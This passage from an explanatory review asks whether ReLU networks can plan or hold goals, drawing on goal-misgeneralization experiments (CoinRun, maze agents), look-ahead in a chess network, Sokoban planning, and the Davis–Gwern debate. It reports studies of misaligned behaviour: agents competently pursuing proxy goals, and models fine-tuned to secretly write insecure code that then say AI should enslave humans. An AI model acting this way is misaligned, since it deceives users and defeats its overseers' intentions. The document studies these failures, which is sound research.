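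*Two Linear Programs are Better than One* (Black, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves an exponential lower bound on the size of ordinary ReLU networks for problems on matroids, which are rules about which items one may choose together. A greedy algorithm finds the most valuable selection under any such rule by going through the items from most to least valuable and taking each one the rule allows. Yet for almost every matroid on n items, a ReLU network that computes the best total value exactly must have a size exponential in n. The proof shows by counting that there are too many matroids for small networks to cover them all, but it doesn't identify a particular hard one.

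These difficulties arise because the networks must be exact for all real-valued inputs. When the inputs are bits, every problem that a program can solve in polynomial time has a network of polynomial size, given by the Boolean circuits described earlier.

### Why the chosen action jumps

In the map example, the lowest cost changes continuously as AB passes 2, but the best first move switches from A to B. A continuous network can't output 1 for "go to A" on one side of that boundary and 0 on the other. Hertrich and Skutella point out the same limitation for the knapsack problem, where a tiny change in the profits can change the best selection of items. Their networks output only the value of that selection.

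The usual solution is to have the network score each action and add a final step that returns the action with the best score. Programmers call this step an argmax, or an argmin if lower scores are better. In the map example, the scores would be

go to A: SA + min(AT, AB + BT) = 2 + min(5, 2) = 4

go to B: SB + BT = 5

and the argmin selects A. Image classifiers already work this way when they turn scores into a label. The complete policy is then constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries.

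Without an argmax, a network can approximate the jump with a steep ramp, but near a tie it will output something in between, such as 0.5. This mixture is harmless in some tasks, and in others the best action doesn't jump at all. The cart's best move changes continuously with its position, and the flows in Hertrich and Sering's pipe network also change continuously. For spanning trees, their neural network outputs only the cost, because the best set of roads can change abruptly.

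### A fixed number of steps

A network that maps an input to an output in one pass performs a fixed number of steps. If it runs Bellman-Ford for only two rounds on the map above, its answer for T is 5, because two rounds cover only routes with at most two roads. It needs a third round to find S–A–B–T. A network whose layers allow for 50 rounds will miss any shortest route with 51 roads.

A network can find long routes with fewer layers if it has more units. A route of up to 2k roads consists of two stretches of up to k roads each, so a network that combines stretches can double the maximum route length in every round. For 1,000 places, ten rounds are enough. Each round takes about a billion comparisons, and the whole computation needs about 100 hidden layers. Bellman-Ford takes about a tenth as many comparisons in total, but needs roughly 10,000 layers.

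Some problems probably have no such shortcut. Hertrich and Sering note that maximum flow belongs to a class of problems that most theorists believe are inherently sequential. If they are, very shallow neural networks of moderate size can't solve maximum flow for large systems of pipes.

### Repetition removes the limit

Every round of Bellman-Ford performs the same computation, so a system can run one small network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. This recurrent network can run for as many rounds as the problem requires.

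Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine by applying the same piecewise linear function repeatedly. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Each unit in the network clips its input to the range from 0 to 1, which two ReLUs can reproduce as σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). A network with 1,058 units can run any program. The simulation takes about four steps for each step of the Turing machine, plus some time to read the input.

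The network stores its memory in stacks, which are lists that it can change only at the top. It represents each stack as one number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is therefore 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Simple formulas work the stack:

- To read the top symbol, compute σ(4q − 2). Here that is σ(1.25) = 1.
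- To remove a 1 from the top, compute 4q − 3. Here that leaves 0.25, which represents a stack holding a single 0.
- To add a 1 to the top, compute q/4 + 3/4.

Because some digits are unused, stacks with a 0 on top are encoded as numbers below 1/2, and stacks with a 1 on top as numbers of at least 3/4. This gap lets a continuous unit distinguish them without error.

The proof requires unlimited precision, because a longer stack needs a number with more digits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number keeps 53 binary digits, and each stored symbol uses two, so a single unit could hold only about 26 symbols. A real system would need more units or external storage to store more.

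Applying a piecewise linear function repeatedly also changes what we can know about its behavior. If the 1,058-unit network runs for 1,000 steps, we can unroll it into an ordinary network with about a million units, which again has finitely many regions. But if the number of steps is unlimited, Siegelmann and Sontag show that no general method can determine whether a given unit will ever output zero, even with a complete description of the piecewise linear function applied at every step.

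### A possible planner is not a trained planner

As with the logic gates, a person chose the weights in all of these constructions, so they don't show that gradient descent would find a planner.

Researchers have trained networks to approximate an existing planner's results, using its correct answers as training examples. Hertrich and Skutella trained networks with three hidden layers to carry out one step of the knapsack method, widening them until the mean squared error was at most 0.005. The width they needed grew faster than linearly with the largest possible profit. They caution that larger networks may simply be harder to train, so this doesn't establish how many units the task requires. Karg and Lucia trained networks to imitate control laws, and their approximations were more accurate and used less memory than those from earlier methods.

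In at least one case, mathematicians know more about what training produces. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem et al., 2025) studies networks trained on a small, carefully chosen set of graphs with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero. It shows that a network that does well enough under these conditions must at least approximately carry out Bellman-Ford. However, as in Xu and colleagues' successful networks, the designers had already built the minimum operation into the network.

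## Evidence of planning and learned goals in trained networks

Some networks learn to play games without a built-in planning method. Researchers have tested whether such networks pursue unintended goals, and have looked inside them for plans and targets. Agents built from ReLU convolutional networks test the function-class argument most directly, because those networks are strictly piecewise linear. The strongest evidence of planning comes from networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, which are not strictly piecewise linear.

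### An agent that runs past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

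This agent's network follows a design called IMPALA, but Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent part, so the agent has no memory and chooses each move from a single image. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) describes what remains as a 15-layer network of convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and residual connections. The network's scores for the possible moves are therefore a piecewise linear function of the pixels, and this function produced competent behavior in pursuit of the wrong goal.

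According to the extrapolation argument, an agent in an unfamiliar situation will flounder. This agent didn't, probably because only the coin had moved and most of what it saw was familiar.

More varied training levels largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected coins elsewhere. As with the red doors, anyone who studied the original levels could have noticed the ambiguity, but could not have told from the levels alone which of the two cues the agent would follow.

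### Did it only learn to go right?

A skeptic can say that the CoinRun agent has no goal. A constant preference for moving right, plus reflexes for jumping and dodging, would produce the same behavior without representing a coin, a wall or a destination.

Several results support this reading. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing the failure, reports that an agent trained in the same way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

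Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall. Their network has two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and in 950 images the coin's presence made no noticeable difference to them. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it, but this one kept going right all 114 times it reached it, even though the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall.

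Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The CoinRun results show that a piecewise linear network can skillfully do the wrong thing, which is enough to cause the harm people worry about, but they don't show that the network represents a goal internally.

Two other experiments with the same kind of network are harder to explain by a preferred direction. In one, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in a maze, as the reward. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, a choice similar to the one between blue doors and red objects in the example from Hubinger and colleagues. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalized by color instead of shape.

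In the other experiment, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

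### A target inside the maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained mouse-like agents to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents later went to that corner even if the cheese was somewhere else. The route there often leads down or left, so an agent could not reach the corner just by moving up and right whenever possible. Exactly one direct route connects any two squares in these mazes, so the correct turn at a fork can depend on walls far away. The network has to compute that turn from one image in a single pass.

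The cheese's location is easier to look for in the network's activity than the corner's, because the cheese moves. The corner never moves, so its location could be built into the weights without appearing in the activity. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents, whose network has 3.5 million weights and the same piecewise linear design. The agent had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right.

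Mini and colleagues first tested the agent in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the walking distance. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues.

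About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

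Setting a single number in one channel to 5.5, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, gave the network a false cheese position and often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching place in the maze. The edit shows that one number can change the destination while the rest of the network still produces a workable route. This is a more specific finding than the presence of information about the cheese's position, which any network whose moves depend on the cheese must carry.

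Editing the channels gave only partial control. Places near the route to the top right corner were easier targets. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability of a correct step along the route to the target was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity at the starting square with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector throughout the maze made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese, though adding it had no effect. Adding or subtracting a fixed vector only changes a layer's biases, so the edited network is still piecewise linear. Piecewise linear networks can therefore include an agent that often seeks cheese and a nearly identical one that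 mostly ignores it.

These experiments are strong evidence against the function-class argument's claim that nothing in such a network could correspond to an aim. They do not show how the network finds its routes or whether it compares several before choosing one.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional search algorithm. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network proposes a move after one forward pass and plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It is a transformer with softmax attention and layer normalization, so it is not piecewise linear.

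The network learned from games in which an earlier version had used search, so it had to predict the results of looking ahead without running the search algorithm. It could have done this by recognizing patterns on the board or by working through future moves internally.

To tell these apart, Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a smaller version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network stores separate information for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information stored at h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

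Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They changed a puzzle slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the network ranked a different move first. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its activity at one square with activity from the altered puzzle. If the network then does worse, it relied on the information at that square. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity at the square of the player's next move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the square that differed and the square of the first move, gave an average reduction of only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

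Jenner and colleagues also found a path for this information. One attention head often links the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting the one attention weight for this link to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they blocked these heads from passing on information from the later move's square in puzzles with longer solutions, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

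The last test used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. The probe identified the square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. On a network with random weights, its accuracy was 15%.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the probe. Together they give good reason to think that the network looks ahead along one line of play, in positions selected to require it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, which they would call search.

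In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it processes several sequences of moves, although its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. It concludes that learned priors (habits from training) override the look-ahead. So finding a planner inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

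### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. An agent design called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, plays the game well. Its network carries a memory from move to move and, in the most studied version, repeats its computation three times before each move. It learns from rewards alone, without being given the rules or a search algorithm.

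DRC networks are not piecewise linear, because they use smooth functions to control what enters and leaves their memory. Since there are finitely many possible games, some piecewise linear function would choose the same moves, but training a ReLU network might not find it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of new levels. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that used the board directly.

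Together, the predictions for the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop during the first few moves of a game. In one example, the agent's plan first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five moves at the start, the predicted routes became more accurate and the agent solved more of the difficult levels. During training, this benefit from extra time appeared together with the internal plans.

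To test whether the plans caused the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent toward the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route, and the percentage when they added random vectors of similar size instead.

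| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Random vectors | Route of a box | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning method from the weights of a similar agent. Of its 96 channels, 59 store paths. A high value at a square in one of them means that a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction from there. The method works roughly as follows:

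- The network starts short path segments at the boxes, the agent and the targets.
- Its weights extend these segments a square or so at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
- Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can replace it.
- If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

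When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored contents of the agent's 59 path channels, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing those of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 by 40 level.

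Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this agent is one. The network does propose, discard and select plans, which matches the search half of the definition from Hubinger and colleagues. Whether it explicitly represents an objective is more debatable. The path values act somewhat like scores, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they don't measure length, even though training penalized every step. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that one connects to the target first, so part of its apparent preference for shorter paths comes from timing. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

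Bush and colleagues also examined a Sokoban agent that comes much closer to being piecewise linear. It has no memory and 24 blocks of convolutions and ReLUs, and only its layer normalization is not piecewise linear. Probe accuracy rose until about the tenth layer for the agent's box plans and about the sixteenth for its plans for its own movements, which suggests that it refines a plan through the layers. It had a working plan by the tenth layer in two of four example levels. Altering the plans in the first layer reliably changed its route. Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they did not test a version without normalization.

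### Repeating a network to solve larger mazes

Networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly can run for longer on larger problems. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained convolutional networks of this kind to mark the solutions of small mazes, using 20 repetitions of the block. The trained networks solved about half of a set of larger mazes with 20 repetitions, and solved more when given more repetitions. Ordinary networks with the same total number of layers did worse on the larger mazes.

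If the repeated block contains only convolutions and ReLUs, such a network is piecewise linear for any fixed number of repetitions.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that the answers of such networks got worse if they ran for very long, which they call overthinking. To prevent this, they gave the repeated block a fresh copy of the maze in every round, so that the maze could not be lost during the computation. They also changed the training method. The resulting networks trained on mazes of 9 by 9 squares and could solve far harder ones.

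The extrapolation argument barely applies to this kind of success, because a larger maze does not move the input along a ray into an outermost region. Its pixels have the same values as before, and a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. Each small patch of a large maze looks like a patch from training, and the network mainly needs more rounds to carry information across the greater distance.

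Mazes can also differ from the training mazes in ways other than size. Knutson, Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, varied the number of openings in the walls and whether the starting point was a dead end. They report failures on mazes where the starting point was not a dead end. This change would not affect Bellman-Ford, so the network had not learned a general method for finding routes, even if it coped with larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues also question the usual explanation that such networks succeed because their repeated computation settles on a fixed answer.

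The maze networks performed well on mazes far larger than those they were trained on, but failed on a change that a person would hardly notice. Testing a network on one kind of difficulty therefore gives little evidence about how it will handle others.

### Changes of character in language models

Language models are not piecewise linear, so experiments on them can't test the function-class argument directly, but they can test whether training on a narrow task affects behavior far from it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving harmful advice. GPT-4o did this about 20% of the time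 on a selected set of questions.

In a comparison experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The broad misbehavior did not appear. The models apparently generalized from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not simply from the flaws in the code.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven. They varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong examples of this. The internal activity that test questions produced in models before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how badly the fine-tuned models would answer particular questions. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity in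 partly the same directions for the training examples and the test questions, although their subjects differed.

These results complicate the slogan that the model is the dataset. The insecure code contains nothing about AI enslaving humans. The much larger body of text from the model's original training presumably includes plenty of characters who write malicious code and also say malicious things, so a defender of the interpolation argument can still appeal to the data as a whole. But the argument then loses most of its practical value, because nobody can read all that text and work out which associations a small set of new examples will strengthen.

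Desirable behavior can carry over in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older version of Anthropic's Claude to give people advice about ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehavior fell to about zero on a test that used fictional dilemmas. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well.

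Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful because it improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. If only distance from the training examples mattered, the most similar examples should have helped at least as much. Transfer seems to have depended on which general pattern the examples taught, and a test that resembles the training data can't distinguish a general pattern from a narrow one.

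## From the kind of function to claims about goals

Researchers have looked for goals in trained networks in two ways. Langosco and colleagues tested for a goal in the behavioral sense by moving the coin in CoinRun and watching where the agent went. Bush and colleagues altered the activity inside a Sokoban network and watched its route change, which tests for a goal in the mechanistic sense. Knowing that a network computes a piecewise linear function doesn't tell us whether it has a goal in either sense.

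### Goals in behavior and goals in the mechanism

In the behavioral sense, a system has a goal if we can predict its behavior well by assuming that it pursues that goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a measure of this kind that MacDermott and colleagues proposed. For a mouse in a maze with cheese, the measure is lowest if the mouse turns at random and highest if it always makes the one best move toward the cheese. Suppose the mouse passes ten forks with two branches each and turns toward the cheese every time. A mouse that turned at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this. A mouse that headed for the cheese but had a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each fork would have a 35% chance.

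In the mechanistic sense, a system has a goal if something inside it represents an objective and the system searches for ways to meet it. A mesa-objective is a goal of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues say that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behavior. They assume that a system that searches will also tend to act as if it had a coherent objective, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such behavior.

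Rajcic and Søgaard find problems with both senses. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so behavior can't show whether the mouse is after it. Goals also come in coarser and finer versions, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin, and these often predict the same actions. The mechanistic approach has a similar problem. Xu and Rivera, for example, trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. They took their training examples from networks trained with sparse or dense loss functions and treated sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness, so their results depend on that choice.

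Rajcic and Søgaard's examples show that a measurement of goal-directedness depends on which goals and environments the researcher considers. They conclude that nobody can measure it objectively, but once those choices are fixed, the result isn't a matter of taste. "Reach the end of the level" predicted the CoinRun agent's moves better than "reach the coin", and anyone who repeated the experiment could check this. Distinguishing "reach the end" from "keep going right" required a test with a passable wall.

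### One kind of function, different goals and mechanisms

The network that finds the shortest route on the five-road map computes two minimums. If we replace both with maximums, it finds the longest route, which has length 7 instead of 4. Both networks have two ReLUs and compute piecewise linear functions, so we can't tell from the kind of function which route a network will find.

We also can't infer a network's mechanism from the exact function it computes. The original network compares partial routes to B and drops the longer one before continuing to T. Another network could calculate the lengths of all three complete routes and take the smallest, which would give the same answer for every input. If every road length is a whole number from 1 to 10, an engineer could also build a lookup table out of ReLU bumps, with an entry for each of the 100,000 combinations. It would match the other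 two networks on all of those combinations without comparing any routes, because whoever filled in the table had already compared them.

The difference appears on inputs outside the table. If the road from A to B grows to 50, the two networks that compare routes give the correct answer, 5. The table has no entry for this input, so every bump is zero and the table outputs 0.

### A lookup table that copies a planner

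Philosophers have long used lookup tables to separate behavior from what produces it. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as well as an adult, using replies that a huge team of people has stored for everything anyone might say to it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports a consensus among philosophers that this machine, now known as Blockhead, would not be intelligent, because it only retrieves answers. The paper argues that language models are more than Blockheads because they can combine patterns from their training text into new outputs, as well as reproduce long passages of it.

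A table can copy a planner in the same way. It stores the action the planner would take for every sequence of observations the planner might receive. The table has every behavioral goal the planner has, but it doesn't predict or compare anything. If the planner would do harm, the table would do the same harm on the inputs it covers, so a system isn't safe just because it has no planner inside.

In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. If the question is taken literally, the table shows that it doesn't. Garrabrant therefore also counted agent-like architecture in the system's history, since running a planner may be the only way to fill in such a table. This version of the question is less useful for trained networks, because gradient descent is itself a search, and it produced all of them, including ordinary image classifiers.

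Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, looks for conditions under which the behavior does imply the structure. For Altair, the structure consists of a model of the world, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of various actions, and a representation of values that ranks those outcomes. The idea is to run every policy of some class in many environments, discard those that perform badly, and ask whether the rest have this structure. The environments must be varied, because a policy without the structure can perform well in a narrow set of them. In mazes without loops, for instance, a policy that follows the left wall always gets out.

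Lookup tables would pass this filter, so Altair suggests also limiting the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations. With ten possible observations at each step, the sequences of 20 steps alone take 10²⁰ rows. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a related post, points out that compression doesn't solve this, because even the most efficiently encoded table grows with the number of entries. One could also require policies to do well in environments for which a given table has no rows.

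Altair hopes for a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a network must have, based on its size, how long it ran and how well it performed. Altair's team worked on the problem in early 2024 but did not reach a precise conjecture. Altair would be just as interested in a proof that some policies perform well everywhere without any such structure.

A large trained network cannot be a complete lookup table, because it has far too few weights to store an answer for every possible input. It must compute its answers in some more compact way, but this need not involve planning. For example, the CoinRun agent's apparent preference for going right also has a short description.

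### World models in capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does derive part of Altair's structure from behavior. It proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions available. The probability P that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. For every goal with at most n subgoals in a row, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

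Anyone who can give such an agent goals and see which actions it chooses can then estimate every P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one, the error is still at most 0.14 when n is 51. Agents that can pursue long sequences of subgoals must therefore have accurate models, even if they often fail.

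The estimates come from offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with a probability of 70%. We ask the agent to make the door open either more than k times in ten presses or at most k times, and it has to commit to one goal with its first move. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6, because that goal has a 65% chance of success. When k is 7 the chance is only 38%, so it chooses "at most k". We can infer from the value of k at which it switches that the probability is about 0.7.

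Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that only cares about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that can't see the whole state or that act partly at random. The extended theorem also requires a narrower range of goals.

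The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's architecture, so it also applies to a ReLU network that meets its conditions. Such a network can therefore encode how the world works even though it applies one affine formula in each region. But the proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies equally to a lookup table that copies a capable planner. Accordingly, Richens and colleagues note that they prove the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't reveal goals, since the person testing the agent supplies them.

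Inferring a goal that nobody supplied is harder. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fully recovering an agent's reward function from its behavior requires knowing its best policy in several different environments. The maze with red doors is a case where one environment isn't enough.

### "Just" a function

Several readers made related points in the comments on *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*. The writer Gwern objected that the post repeated an old fallacy built on the word "just". We can say that a tiger is just a set of atoms, or that a program is just a list of bits, without learning what either will do. With a suitable encoding, an advanced AI is just a position in the digits of pi. That position is a harmless whole number, but it doesn't follow that the AI is harmless. Gwern concluded that the argument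 is empty because it applies to everything.

Davis replied that he had not written the post for people like Gwern. He had noticed that LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, gave him a markedly different picture of deep learning from standard textbooks, whose writers don't see agents as their subject. He wanted to describe the difference to readers who had not opened a textbook. He was not denying that AI is dangerous. In the post, he had said that the opacity of these systems plausibly poses grave risks, and he had not claimed that everything would turn out well.

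Gwern's objection defeats the function-class argument, but Davis doesn't make that argument. A description that fits everything can still correct a mistaken picture, such as the idea that training a network is like taming an animal. But the picture of curve fitting can also mislead. Another reader pointed out that "function approximator" makes most people think of fitting a polynomial to some points, which differs from deep learning in many ways.

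A third commenter wrote that the phrase leaves out how the function is computed, and proposed "approximative function calculator" instead. A network has some internal process that turns inputs into outputs, and its limited resources rule out some processes. Looking a few moves ahead helps so much in a game such as chess that training might well find a process that does so. Jenner and colleagues found evidence of such look-ahead in Leela's network.

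Which functions training will find is also hard to predict. One reader of Davis's post gave the example of learning whether a few particular bits in a long string contain an odd number of ones, when some of the training examples are wrong. A tiny circuit of XOR gates computes this function almost perfectly, yet neural networks need exponential resources to learn it. Networks did learn to predict how proteins fold, which scientists had failed to reduce to rules despite decades of work. The reader asked in what sense the first function is complicated and the second simple. Another reader suggested that a small circuit can still be hard to find if a vast number of other circuits could have produced the same evidence.

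Millière and Buckner call the general mistake behind such arguments the redescription fallacy. The mistake is to conclude that a system can't have some ability because its operations are merely statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of firing neurons. The conclusion follows only with evidence that no system of that kind can have the ability.

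Sometimes that evidence exists, as in Minsky and Papert's proof that a single layer of threshold units can't compute XOR. A similar proof for the function-class argument would have to show that no piecewise linear function can compare plans, but the shortest-route network is a counterexample.

According to Millière and Buckner, knowing a model's architecture, training objective, size and training data is often not enough to tell what it can do. They call for experiments on the behavior and inner workings of trained models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recommend asking which mechanisms perform a particular task within a single model, instead of ranking language models as a class. The same advice applies to questions about goals, since one network could plan ahead in some situations and rely on memorized responses in others.

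### What a low loss implies

The loss argument doesn't depend on piecewise linearity. Davis argues that a loss is a formula for scoring a fit to data, so a network couldn't inherit it as a goal. One reader replied that Yudkowsky and Davis use the word "loss" differently. Davis means only the formula, such as squared error, while Yudkowsky also includes the training data, and the formula and data together do determine which outputs are good.

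The researcher Abram Demski developed this reply further. He treats the loss and the data together as an environment in which the network acts by producing outputs. If training reached the lowest possible loss, the network would be an optimal policy in that environment, with the loss as its utility function. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a network has internalized its loss. A perfectly trained network has internalized it in the behavioral sense on its training data, even if nothing inside the network represents the loss.

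A function can minimize a loss on the original data without pursuing a low loss anywhere else. In the earlier example of summarizing 0, 0 and 3 by a single constant, the constant 1 minimizes the squared error. If we add a fourth number, 9, the best constant becomes 3. A system that pursued a low squared error would change its answer to 3, but the constant stays at 1.

Demski makes the same point about networks. Even if a network reaches the lowest possible loss, any search it has learned may not explicitly aim at that loss. People also want to use networks on new inputs, where training has not selected their behavior, so we have to rely on the network's implicit bias there. In the maze with red doors, heading for doors and heading for red things both minimize the loss.

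Demski adds that a network that cared only about its loss on the training data would probably not do anything catastrophic, because it would not plan for any world beyond that data. But it might not do what people want either.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applies an argument like Davis's to reinforcement learning. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the network. If the robot has never acted to get the button pressed, training has not strengthened any such motive, so there is no particular reason to expect the robot to seize the button.

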